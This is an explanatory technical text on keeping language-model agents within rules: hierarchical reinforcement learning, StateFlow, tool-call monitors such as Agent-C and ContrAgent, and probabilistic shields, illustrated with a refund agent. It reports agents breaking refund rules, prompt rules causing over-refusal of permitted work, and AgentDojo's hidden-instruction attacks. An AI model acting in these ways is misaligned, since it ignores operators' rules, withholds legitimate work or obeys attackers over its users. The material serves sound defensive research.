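An option is a stretch of behaviour that the agent can choose like a single action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed options as the smallest extension of reinforcement learning that could handle actions of varying length. An option consists of the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. The shop could turn Verify into an option that may start once the agent has identified the customer and stops when the check returns or a call fails.

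An option usually contains a complete policy, whereas an abstract machine can leave choices open at every level. But the agent may have much more freedom outside the options. In Klissarov and colleagues' formulation, it chooses from both the options and its primitive actions, the single steps it could already take. If the shop adds Verify as an option alongside the seven tools, the agent has eight choices. It can still behave in the best possible way, but it can also still pay a refund before checking anything.

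In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) instead replaces the primitive actions with options, which may leave the agent unable to represent any near-optimal policy. A designer can restore a primitive action by writing it as an option that may start anywhere and stops after one step. But restoring every primitive action alongside the longer options gives the agent more alternatives at each decision and makes it search the full range of policies, which can slow its learning. Abel therefore thinks it is often prudent to leave the primitive actions out.

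When an agent can act only through options, the conditions for starting each option can restrict the order of its actions. A refund option that can start only after a successful check enforces the same order of calls as the state machine. Klissarov and colleagues point out that researchers often let every option start anywhere, which leaves out such restrictions.

Designers must also decide whether the agent may abandon an option halfway. If a customer writes during Verify that the missing parcel has arrived, an agent that always finishes its options will complete the check first. Letting it reconsider after every call would allow it to skip the rest of the check, but it would have to make more decisions.

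### What "best" means when the task has parts

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes Dietterich's MAXQ method, in which the designer specifies when a subtask ends, which actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and how desirable each way of ending is. The agent learns how to reach a good ending. The score for an ending is called a pseudo-reward because it guides learning inside the subtask without counting as real reward.

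Dietterich's main illustration is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares that must collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to one of four. The task has two subtasks, Get and Put, which both use a third, Navigate. An ordinary learner has 500 states and six actions, so it must learn 3,000 values. The values for Navigate depend only on the square, the target and the direction, not on the passenger, so there are 25 × 4 × 4 = 400 of them, and Get and Put can share them.

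The sharing works because MAXQ splits the value of a choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward while the agent carries out subtask a. C(i, s, a) is the expected reward from the end of a until the larger task i is complete, discounted for the time a takes. When the taxi is deciding how to navigate to the passenger, V(a, s) is the same whatever the passenger's destination.

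With tasks divided in this way, an agent can be the best possible in three senses:

- An optimal policy has the highest expected return of all policies.
- A hierarchically optimal policy has the highest expected return of all policies that follow the machine or hierarchy.
- In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask has the policy that is best for its own rewards and pseudo-rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. What the caller does afterwards plays no part.

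The value lost to the constraint is the difference between the value of an optimal policy and that of a hierarchically optimal one. A recursively optimal policy can have an even lower value.

Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle, and the shop makes checking the claim a subtask that can end in two ways. A quick check loses 1 point in waiting time and confirms only that the customer bought the kettle. A full check loses 2 points and confirms the damage from a photograph. The subtask has no pseudo-rewards, and there is no discounting. The full check makes the later steps more valuable because the agent can then settle the case properly.

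| Check | Best permitted action afterwards | Total | Replacement afterwards (forbidden) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick (−1) | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Full (−2) | 8 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

The optimal policy makes a full check and sends a replacement, for 10 points. The hierarchically optimal policy makes a full check and takes the best permitted action, for 6. The recursively optimal policy earns only 3. It makes a quick check because the check is solved using only its own rewards, which are −1 for a quick check and −2 for a full one. Even the best choice in the main task can't then recover the lost points, because no case arrives with a photograph. The rules reduce the score by 4 points, and solving the check in isolation reduces it by another 3.

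A pseudo-reward can fix this. If the shop gives the full check a bonus of more than 1 point, the subtask will choose it, and the total rises to 6. But the designer has to guess how useful each ending will be to the rest of the task, which Dietterich acknowledges can be difficult. The shop could also make the quick check and the full check separate subtasks and let the main task choose between them. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had missed the problem because it doesn't arise when each subtask has a single end state, as theirs did.

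Parr and Russell's learner would find the 6-point policy without either repair. Its updates run from one choice point to the next, so the value of the later refund reaches the choice between the two checks. A designer might still accept recursive optimality because it makes parts reusable. If the shop also handles warranty claims, a check learned without regard to its caller can serve both procedures. Parr and Russell's method has to treat a machine with two callers as two machines, and the agent learns each from scratch. Much of MAXQ's advantage also depends on letting subtasks ignore irrelevant facts, as Navigate ignores the passenger. Dietterich found that without this, MAXQ learned about as fast as Parr and Russell's method or more slowly.

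A MAXQ agent can also recover some lost value after training if it uses its learned values to choose again at every step, instead of waiting for a subtask to end. This requires extra learning, because the agent needs values for states in the middle of subtasks. The agent also no longer follows the hierarchy, so the shop could use this method only if something else still prevented forbidden calls.

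With a full model of the environment, a designer can calculate the loss from using the machine by subtracting the value of the best policy with it from the value of the best policy without it, as the two planning runs in the maze would allow. Without a model, the only bound that always holds is too loose to be useful. If every reward lies between −50 and 10 and γ = 0.9, for example, the loss can't exceed 60 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 600 points. Examining the machine doesn't narrow this bound, because the loss depends on what the forbidden actions would have earned. The further loss from recursive optimality has no better general limit. For example, the check would still end quickly even if the best permitted action after a full check were worth 800 points.

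Abel's first requirement is that any such simplification still allow near-optimal behaviour, and one chapter of the thesis studies combinations of grouped states and options that preserve value. A designer who builds options to preserve value can aim to guarantee that little is lost, but a shop that bans replacements to prevent fraud has no guarantee about how much value it gives up.

### StateFlow

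*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the state machine to language models. The usual alternative at the time was the ReAct loop, with one long prompt for the whole task. Wu and colleagues doubted that a model could always judge its own progress correctly, so they tracked progress with a state machine instead.

A StateFlow machine has a set of states, one of them initial and some final. Entering a state triggers a fixed series of operations, such as adding an instruction, calling the model and running the command it wrote. A transition rule then picks the next state from the current state and the history. The rule can check for a fixed piece of text, such as "Error" in a tool's output, or use a language model to judge whether a condition holds. A limit on the number of transitions prevents endless loops.

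Wu and colleagues derived one machine from a worked example of a database task. The agent first guessed at a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The query failed because the table didn't exist, and the agent then listed the tables and inspected one. Wu and colleagues put this exploration first, so their machine begins by listing the tables, then moves through Observe, Solve and Verify to End, with an Error state for failed commands. It moves to Solve if the model successfully inspects a table, and to Verify, where the model assesses its own answer, if the model successfully runs a query.

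The commands the model writes therefore influence its path. The states change the model's instruction but leave every command available, so a model that ignores its instruction in Solve can still write a different command. For the refund agent, such a design would make an early refund less likely but still possible.

The main test used the 1,034 database questions in InterCode SQL. The models were the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, which are now several generations old. Wu and colleagues also tried a refined ReAct prompt whose examples followed the better order of steps.

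| Design | GPT-3.5 success | GPT-3.5 cost | GPT-4 success | GPT-4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.68% | $17.70 | 60.16% | $147 |
| ReAct with the better order | 57.74% | $18.10 | 57.93% | $141 |
| StateFlow | 63.73% | $3.82 | 69.34% | $36 |

With GPT-3.5, the StateFlow state machine beat the original prompt by 13 points. A refined prompt that described the better order, without a machine, gained roughly 7 points, so the other 6 came from the machine and its separate instructions. With GPT-4, the refined prompt did slightly worse than the original, and StateFlow beat both by at least 9 points. So describing the order in a prompt was a less reliable way to use the same knowledge.

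Most of the savings come from shorter prompts. The ReAct prompt had 2,043 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers charge for), and the agent sent the whole prompt at every turn. StateFlow's longest instruction had 400 tokens. A company that pays less for repeated text than providers charged at the time would save less.

Wu and colleagues then removed states one at a time, using GPT-3.5. Without the Error state, success fell by about 5 points, to 58.80%, and the share of commands that failed rose from 6.82% to 11.6%. The model could still correct mistakes in Verify, but it corrected fewer of them. Removing Observe lowered success slightly more, to 57.83%, even though the model still had an instruction in Solve to inspect tables when necessary. Without Verify, success fell by only 1.45 points. Chance could explain a difference that small, since a success rate measured on 1,034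 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The model entered the Error state in 20% of runs on the hardest questions and 9% on the easy ones, so a designer who tests only on easy cases might think the state unnecessary.

On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, GPT-3.5 completed 83.3% of 134 tasks with StateFlow and 55.5% with ReAct, at less than half the cost. Most failures happened in the state where the agent has to find the right object. The model invented a location for it, picked up the wrong thing or wandered in circles. Dividing the states more finely raised success to 88.8% and lowered the cost by another 15%. Wu and colleagues warn that finer states make a state machine harder to define. The tasks here follow six known types, and the extra work is most likely to be worthwhile in such cases.

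The advantage on ALFWorld has probably shrunk since then. In Qiu and colleagues' later comparison, a fixed program beat the free loop by only 6 points, compared with 28 points earlier. The models and designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but the drop fits the expectation that better models need less help keeping track of a simple task.

### A current state machine for long tasks

*MarkovSim*, the system for engineering simulations, follows StateFlow's design but lets the model choose the path more directly. The agent ends a stage by naming the next one, and MarkovSim makes the move only if it is on the list of moves permitted from the current stage. Some actions are also restricted by stage. The agent can request a search of the simulation software's manual only during verification, so it writes its first attempt from memory and looks things up after an error.

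Its exits resemble those of the refund agent. From the verification stage, the agent can ask the engineer when it is unsure, and it must ask after a fixed number of failed repairs. A separate exception stage pauses the run if the agent breaks down, and the work later resumes where it stopped. When the agent discovers a fault in an earlier step, it writes the repair as another attempt at the current step, without moving the machine back, and then checks everything the repair touched.

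The stages also determine what the language model reads. Each time the agent newly enters generation, verification or refinement, the software discards the conversation and builds a new starting text from the current step's plan, a summary of the model built so far and the location of the saved records. That text stayed at about 11,000 tokens throughout, and the total context never reached 55,000, even in a run of 1,144 calls to the language model. This applies the Markov condition, since the agent can forget how it reached a stage as long as the new text and the records contain everything that matters for the next decision.

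With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system came within 10% of the reference answer in 16 of 18 runs (three on each of six problems). The experiment had no comparison system and removed no stages, so it can't show how much the state machine contributed. The agent also had help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which played the engineer, reviewed the work 134 times and made 27 corrections, all about the engineering rather than the software.

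The record of repairs better shows where such a machine falls short. The agent made 134 repairs, 117 of which addressed a fault in the step where it arose. Eight faults got past the checks on their own step, and the agent later fixed seven. One of the two failed runs ended when the agent damaged the model while trying to correct a unit mismatch between steps. In the other, a stress value had the wrong sign, which neither the checks nor the reviewer caught. A state machine can send the agent to a repair stage only after a check has failed, and checks on single steps are poorly suited to detecting a conflict between two steps that are each correct alone.

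## Enforcing the rules while the agent runs

Writing a state machine doesn't stop the agent from making calls that the machine doesn't permit. In StateFlow, each state only changes the model's instructions, whereas MarkovSim's software blocks any move that isn't on its list. The shop also has to choose how to enforce the rules for its refund agent.

### Methods of enforcement

| Method | What the agent sees | What the method guarantees | How it fails |
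|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | The rules, as text | Nothing | The agent ignores a rule or refuses permitted work |
| Mask | Only the permitted actions | The agent can't choose a forbidden action | Deadlock, if no action is left |
| Block and retry | Usually nothing, until the attempts run out | No forbidden call runs | The agent keeps proposing the same call |
| Override | The result of an action it didn't choose | A prescribed action replaces the forbidden one | The replacement does harm of its own |
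| Monitor at the tool-call boundary | A refusal, with a reason | No call runs that breaks a rule the monitor can evaluate | The agent gives up, or a badly written rule blocks permitted work |

An instruction in the prompt needs no extra software, but the model can ignore it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who had paid by credit card and demanded a refund to PayPal. The agent's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund to PayPal.

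A mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. With a language model, the software can leave a forbidden tool off the list for that turn, or set the probability of writing the tool's name to zero. The second technique requires the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Kamath and colleagues point out that commercial providers don't expose these. A mask on tool names also can't prevent a refund of the wrong amount, because the model writes the amount after the name.

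The agent is deadlocked if the rules permit no action. The shop's state machine avoids this because Start permits "identify" and every stage between Start and Closed permits escalation.

With block-and-retry, the agent can write any call, and software checks the call before running it. Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, works this way. With an open model, Agent-C discards a rejected call back to the tool's name and has the model write another, with a penalty on repeating the violation. With a commercial model, Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt, which uses more tokens. After a fixed number of attempts, it stops and gives the model an error message with the possible reasons. Some limit is necessary because a model can keep proposing the forbidden call. If it does so in 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, five in a row will all fail 59% of the time.

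How well an override works depends on the replacement action. In a driving example from *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a hand-written rule adjusts the car's distances for following, yielding and overtaking when another vehicle is within 10 metres. A language model wrote a cruder rule for the same purpose, which stops the car suddenly whenever an obstacle comes within five metres. Stopping suddenly prevents a collision with the obstacle but may cause a vehicle behind to hit the car.

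A monitor at the tool-call boundary, between the agent and its tools, reads the record of calls so far. It can respond to a violation in several ways, including blocking or overriding the call. In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues' rule language, each rule has a trigger, such as a bank transfer; a condition, such as a recipient outside the family; and one of four responses: stop the run, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or have the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination returns the decision to the model, so it guarantees much less than the other responses.

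Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot that received both dangerous and harmless instructions. With their hand-written rules, the robot completed none of the dangerous tasks. Its success rate on the harmless tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating the rules' conditions took about a millisecond, while an average run took almost ten seconds.

Rules written by a language model caused more trouble. When asked to prevent harm from pouring liquids, the model banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. The shop could make the same mistake by turning "be careful with refunds on opened goods" into a ban on those refunds.

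### A rule about order

AgentSpec's conditions can read the earlier actions in a run, but the author of a rule has to program the search through them. Temporal logic provides a notation for rules about order. It extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to later points in a trace, which here is the list of calls in the order the agent made them. The version for finite traces suits agents because their runs end. It has four main operators:

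- X p: p is true of the next call.
- F p: p is true of this call or some later one.
- G p: p is true of this call and every later one.
- p U q: q is true of this call or some later one, and p is true of every call before that.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use this logic in a monitor named ContrAgent. One of their sample rules is the one the shop needs, "no refund before the rules are checked":

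(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The first half requires a check at some point and no refund before it. The second half covers cases with no refund at all. Without it, a case the agent escalates before checking anything would break the rule, because U requires the check to happen eventually.

To turn the formula into a program, one can work out what it still requires after each call:

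- After "identify" or "look up", both halves require exactly what they did before, so the formula is unchanged.
- After "check", the first half is true whatever happens next, so nothing remains to satisfy.
- After a refund with no earlier check, both halves are false, and no later call can repair them.

There are only three different remainders, and each becomes a state of an automaton, a machine that reads a trace and accepts or rejects it.

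| Stage | After "check" | After "refund" | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet (start) | Checked | Broken | No check yet |
| Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The automaton accepts a trace that ends in "No check yet" or "Checked" and rejects one that ends in "Broken". On the permitted trace "identify, look up, check, refund", it stays in "No check yet" for two calls, moves to "Checked" at the third and remains there. On the forbidden trace "identify, look up, refund", it moves to "Broken" at the third call.

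A monitor runs this test before the refund takes place. Because the call would lead to Broken, the monitor refuses it and leaves the automaton in "No check yet". The agent can then run the check and propose the refund again. ContrAgent's refusal identifies the rule and, where possible, the call the agent should make first.

A single rule of this kind allows 1,790 of the 2,800 sequences of one to four calls, while the shop's list allows five. The rule permits a check followed by three refunds, for example, so the shop would need another rule to cap the number of refunds. ContrAgent can express that second rule by comparing a running count with a limit.

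The rule also has two loopholes. As written, it accepts any call to the check tool, even one that timed out or found no valid claim. It would also let the agent check one order and refund another. Agent-C's rule language can close both by comparing the details of two calls. Its rule for the second loophole would be

Before(refund(order = o₁), True, check(order = o₂), o₁ == o₂),

which requires an earlier check of the same order for every refund. The shop can add a condition on what that check returned. Agent-C can also consult the shop's own records, and in the PayPal case it compared the requested account with the payment method stored for the order. The agent then refused the payment and passed the case to a person. This works only if the records stay the same while Agent-C decides. If a colleague refunded the order in that moment, the agent could pay the customer a second time.

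### What blocking can't do

The shop may also want the agent to confirm every refund to the customer. In temporal logic this is

G (refund → F confirm),

where → means "if … then". After a refund, the automaton waits in a stage that doesn't count as success, and it leaves that stage once the confirmation goes out. No call breaks this rule. The agent breaks it by ending the run without confirming, so the monitor has nothing to block. "No refund before the check" is different because one identifiable call breaks it, and refusing that call is enough to enforce it.

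ContrAgent keeps the confirmation rule open until the agent tries to finish. It then reminds the agent of the missing confirmation and records a failure if the agent still doesn't make it. A stricter version, G (refund → X confirm), makes confirmation the only call permitted next after a refund. The monitor can refuse any other call, but the agent can still stop without confirming. Agent-C also checks for outstanding obligations when the agent tries to end a run, and marks the run as an error if it finds one.

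Software can carry out the missing action itself when the action needs no judgement. The shop's code could send a standard confirmation with the order number and amount, but it couldn't so easily write the summary a colleague needs to take over a disputed case.

An obligation and a prohibition can combine to leave the agent unable to obey both. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation message after a refund but forbids messages to customer 812, who has asked not to receive any. Once the agent refunds this customer, it has to break one of the two rules. ContrAgent wouldn't block the refund, because it checks each rule separately while the agent runs, and neither rule prohibits the refund. Its advance search for conflicts would also miss the problem, because it looks for at least one run that satisfies all the rules, and a run without refunds satisfies them.

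Agent-C would block this refund to customer 812 because no continuation after it would satisfy all the rules together. It checks for such a continuation before each call, using a solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows leaves at least one continuation that satisfies the rules. That continuation may still fail in practice, because the solver has no information about whether, for example, the mail server is working.

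### ContrAgent on written procedures

Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with two parts. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as a valid authorisation from the company's systems, and the guarantee describes what the agent must then do. This division helps an operator see whether the agent or its surroundings caused a failure. A language model drafts both parts as formulas from a policy document, and the software translates them back into plain language for a person to review. While the agent runs, ContrAgent stores only what each formula still requires, so checking a call takes no longer late in a run than at the start.

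Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains, including banks, hotels and libraries. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on 40 tasks per domain. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks that it left undone.

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
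|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model's safety score means little on its own, since a judge that refused every call would score 100%. The prompt's problem was also excessive caution, and it got worse as the procedures grew. This table gives success on permitted tasks by the number of constraints in the procedure:

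| Constraints | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 87% | 62% | 73% | 48% | 18% |
| ContrAgent | 78% | 77% | 86% | 83% | 100% |

With only one or two constraints, the prompt did better than ContrAgent, and both had perfect safety. The nine-point difference may be chance because the groups are small, but these results give a shop with two simple rules no reason to add a monitor for this kind of model. With ten or more constraints, the gap is far too large to dismiss as chance.

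With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate dropped from 90% to 68%, because a monitor that refuses a wrong call can't supply the right one. Even the stronger model sometimes failed to recover from a refusal. In the healthcare tasks, its success rate was 90% without rules and 83% with ContrAgent, because the agent didn't try again after a refusal, although it was allowed to.

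The test favours ContrAgent because SOPBench supplies its procedures as explicit structures of conditions, which the software could compile directly, whereas a company usually starts with prose. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, which makes the open-source software they developed ContrAgent from. The comparison doesn't include an agent with both the rules in its prompt and a monitor, which a careful company would probably use.

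Xiao and colleagues also applied the same contracts to recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. The monitor would have blocked less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and the highest share was 4.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B.

The monitor missed more than it wrongly blocked. It caught about 75% of the unsafe runs overall, ranging from 54.7% to 100% for individual models. The lowest figure was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% safety that model reached in the live test. If the monitor had caught only 54.7% of the violations there, safety would have risen from 32% to about 69%. The recorded runs may contain subtler violations, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. It attributes the misses to missing rules rather than misread calls. When the researchers gave the monitor perfect information about whether the decisive action had succeeded, detection rose by only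 0.3 percentage points.

Blocking malicious tool calls cannot stop every attack, because some cause harm without one. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, calendar entries and search results that an agent reads. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models and blocked calls that acted on a target introduced by such text, unless the target was legitimate for the task. This reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious call, for instance because the attacker only wanted to change the agent's written answer. The lists of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own solutions, whereas a company would have to compile its own.

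Agent-C's developers compared it directly with AgentSpec on simulated shop and airline tasks. Agents built on open models averaged 37.79% compliance with the rules without enforcement, 73.8% with DynaGuard (a second model that judges calls), 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C's proof already implies the 100% score if the written rules match the ones in the test.

The agents also completed more tasks with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 71.8% without enforcement to 75.2% with it, and GPT-5's rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent also followed the rules. An agent that reached the right result by a forbidden route therefore got no credit until Agent-C steered it onto a permitted one.

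### How to compute a shield

The shop's rule about checks depends only on calls the agent has made or proposes to make. In other settings, an action's danger depends on what someone else does next. For example, a warehouse robot that enters a corridor may or may not meet another robot. Early shields, such as the one by Alshiekh and colleagues, were built to rule out unsafe states entirely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) extended shields to environments where outcomes depend partly on chance and complete safety is often impossible.

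Their method needs a model of the part of the environment that matters for safety, including the probability of each move by the other agents. It leaves out rewards, which makes the model much smaller. From this model, software calculates the chance that each available action leads to a violation, on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. To keep the calculation manageable, a shield can look only k steps ahead. The risk of action a in state s is then

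risk_k(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min risk_{k−1}(s′, a′).

The sum covers every possible next state s′, weighted by its probability, and the minimum covers the actions a′ available in s′. A state that breaks the safety rule counts as 1, and a safe state with no steps left counts as 0.

For example, a robot that turns left has a 30% chance of reaching the next junction at the same time as another robot. If that happens, even its safest next move has a 20% chance of causing a collision. There is no risk of collision if it arrives alone, so the risk of turning left is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%.

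The shield then compares these risks with a threshold. A relative threshold, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

The shield blocks nothing when δ = 0 and allows only the safest actions when δ = 1. When δ = 0.5, it allows actions that are at most twice as risky as the safest one. It always allows the safest action, so it can't cause a deadlock.

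An absolute threshold, λ, allows every action whose risk is at most λ. This can cause a deadlock if every available action has a risk above λ. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a fallback that permits the safest action in that case.

The two thresholds can lead to very different decisions. The table below gives invented probabilities that the shop will pay the wrong person within the next few calls. Escalation also has some risk, since a fraudster may deceive the human colleague.

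| | Ordinary case | Suspicious case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a refund | 3% | 40% |
| Risk of store credit | 1% | 20% |
| Risk of escalation | 0.6% | 12% |
| Allowed with δ = 0.5 | credit, escalation | credit, escalation |
| Allowed with λ = 5% | all three | escalation (by the fallback) |

The relative threshold blocks a refund with a 3% risk in the ordinary case and allows credit with a 20% risk in the suspicious one. If escalation had no risk, any δ above zero would block every refund and credit that carried any risk, and the agent would have to escalate every case. An absolute threshold suits the shop better because its agent nearly always has a safe option, while a relative threshold suits a robot in traffic, which may have no safe option and still has to move.

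Neither threshold limits the risk of a whole run, because small risks accumulate over many decisions. Each estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, although the shield permits riskier choices later. Könighofer and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that assumes the most dangerous later behaviour. It would give stronger guarantees but block more actions.

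### The cost of looking ahead

A designer can calculate the risks for every situation before the agent starts and store them in a table. The shield then only has to look them up, but the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Könighofer and colleagues report that, in a case comparable to their own, the calculation took about six hours on a standard laptop for a shield that looked 10 steps ahead.

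Their alternative is to calculate risks during the run, and only for the next decision. They tested it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake must collect its apples without hitting its own body or the other snake. A snake can turn only at crossings. While it moves along a corridor, the software works out where both snakes could be when that snake reaches the next crossing and calculates the risk of each exit. If the other snake makes a choice in the meantime, the software can update the result.

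The researchers timed 200 such calculations for each distance. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest case. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average, but about three seconds at worst. At close to 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest calculations took minutes. The time grows exponentially because each additional crossing within range multiplies the number of positions to consider.

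If the horizon is too short, the agent can pass every test and still end up somewhere with no safe exit. Könighofer and colleagues advise looking further ahead than the longest stretch between two decisions. They can't guarantee that a calculation will finish in time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait. There is plenty of time when a factory robot's tasks take minutes, but almost none when an agent must decide at every step, which is also when the number of possible futures grows fastest.

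With a horizon of 15 steps, a simple learning agent never lost a training game through a collision. However, more advanced agents trained with a shield collided more often after the researchers removed it than agents trained without one. A strict shield (λ = 1%) also somewhat reduced performance, because it kept the snake away from apples that carried even a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to collect its own.

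All these risks come from a model, so errors in the model become errors in the shield. Jansen and colleagues learn how the other agents behave by observing them in small arenas, and stop when more data would barely change the model. A shop could estimate from past cases how often refunds go to the wrong person, but fraudsters change their methods once they find out what the shop blocks. If the true risk of a refund in the ordinary case were 6% instead of the estimated 3%, a shield with λ = 5% would keep allowing refunds whose risk is above its threshold.

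## Measuring the effect on task performance

A monitor can guarantee that the refund agent never pays before checking the claim, but that doesn't mean the agent will settle more cases correctly. To find out whether it does, the shop has to run the agent with and without the constraint and compare the results. Researchers who have made such comparisons report gains, losses and no difference, partly because they constrained different things and measured success in different ways.

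### Setting up a fair comparison

The constrained and unconstrained agents should use the same model, tools, cases and written procedure. Wording alone can change the results more than a constraint does. Schabert and Peters rewrote business procedures so that each step named its tool, gave exact thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases, with words such as MUST and SHOULD to show how binding each instruction was. With the whole procedure in its prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 61% of tasks before the rewriting and 83% after it. In earlier trials, adding only the binding words made almost no difference. If only the constrained agent had received the rewritten procedure, evaluators would have mistaken the gain from the rewriting for an effect of the constraint.

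The two versions should also be allowed the same number of model calls, or the comparison should at least report how many each used. Calling the model twice per turn gives it a second chance to detect a mistake, whatever the rules are.

Running both versions on the same cases makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the shop replays 125 old cases and the versions disagree on 12 of them. Only the constrained agent is right on ten of those, and only the free agent is right on the other two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. A split at least as uneven as seven to five would occur about 77% of the time, so that result would be little evidence that either version is better.

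No single number covers everything the shop wants to know.

| Measure | For the refund agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Share of cases with the right result | Whether the agent made the required checks |
| Adherence | Share of runs in which it carried out enough of the procedure | Whether the result was right |
| Grounded success | Share of all runs with a right result and enough of the procedure | Anything that "enough" lets through |
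| Path consistency | Share of runs that follow the most common sequence of calls | Whether the other sequences had a good reason |
| Wrongly refused work | Share of permitted requests it turned down | Forbidden requests it carried out |
| Cost | Money and time per run | Damage from wrong results |

Success and grounded success can move in opposite directions. Suppose a free agent gets 80 of 100 cases right but skips the procedure in five of those, while a constrained agent gets 76 right and follows the procedure in all of them. Success falls from 80% to 76%, but grounded success rises from 75% to 76%.

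### Step-by-step release on business procedures

Schabert and Peters ran the largest trial of this kind, with 15,475 runs. Their tasks come from *SOP-Bench*, a benchmark that Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) built at Amazon. For the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated procedures, tools and data, and people checked them. The team then added clutter like that in real manuals, including irrelevant detail and redundant tools. Two common agent designs completed only 27% and 48% of the tasks. When the agents had far more tools than a task needed, they called a wrong one nearly every time. A revised version, *SOP Bench*, has more than 2,000 tasks, with procedures written by human experts.

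Schabert and Peters took 13 domains from this benchmark, such as classifying dangerous goods, admitting patients and detecting referral fraud. They ran four open-weight models, from the small Ministral 3 8B to Kimi K2.5. Each model attempted every task once with the whole procedure in its prompt and once with the same procedure, identically worded, released step by step. The main results cover 12 domains, with about 1,880 runs per model and design. In this table, adherence means the agent called at least half the tools expected for the task, and the brackets give 95% intervals for the change in percentage points.

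| Model | Adherence | Grounded success | Change in grounded success | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +6.5 (3.4 to 9.6) | +2.3 (−0.7 to 5.4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | +0.4 (−2.2 to 3.0) | −2.5 (−5.1 to −0.1) |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −2.9 (−5.2 to −0.5) | −4.7 (−6.9 to −2.4) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −1.7 (−4.0 to 0.7) | −3.8 (−6.0 to −1.5) |

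With step-by-step release, every model followed more of the procedure than it did with the whole procedure in the prompt, but the three stronger models got fewer answers right. The drop comes from a fall in ungrounded answers, which are correct results from runs below the adherence threshold. These made up 2.1% to 4.5% of runs with the whole procedure in the prompt and 0.2% to 0.3% with step-by-step release.

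The problem was worst in a domain called "know your business", where the agent has to verify a company's details. With the procedure in the prompt, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded, meaning the agent hadn't completed enough of the procedure to support them. Kimi got 71 of 90 tasks right, but 34 of those answers were ungrounded. With step-by-step release it got 54 right, all grounded, which was 17 more grounded answers but 17 fewer correct answers overall. DeepSeek fell from 73 correct answers (81%), 36 of them ungrounded, to 35 (39%), while its number of grounded answers barely changed. A bank that must prove it made each check would still prefer step-by-step release, because it couldn't use ungrounded answers, but a company that cares only about the result would not.

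About 4.2 points of the small model's 6.5-point gain come from fewer of its correct answers being ungrounded. The other 2.3 points come from additional correct answers and could be due to chance. Ministral's accuracy within adherent runs fell from 80% to 71%. Schabert and Peters attribute this to hard cases that the model used to abandon and now completes, often with a wrong answer.

### Which procedures gained

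Averaged over the four models, grounded success rose in six domains and fell in six. The table gives the change in percentage points for Ministral, Kimi and the four-model average.

| Domain | Ministral | Kimi | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic spoofing detection | +58 | +20 | +39.8 |
| Patient intake | +11 | −7 | +13.3 |
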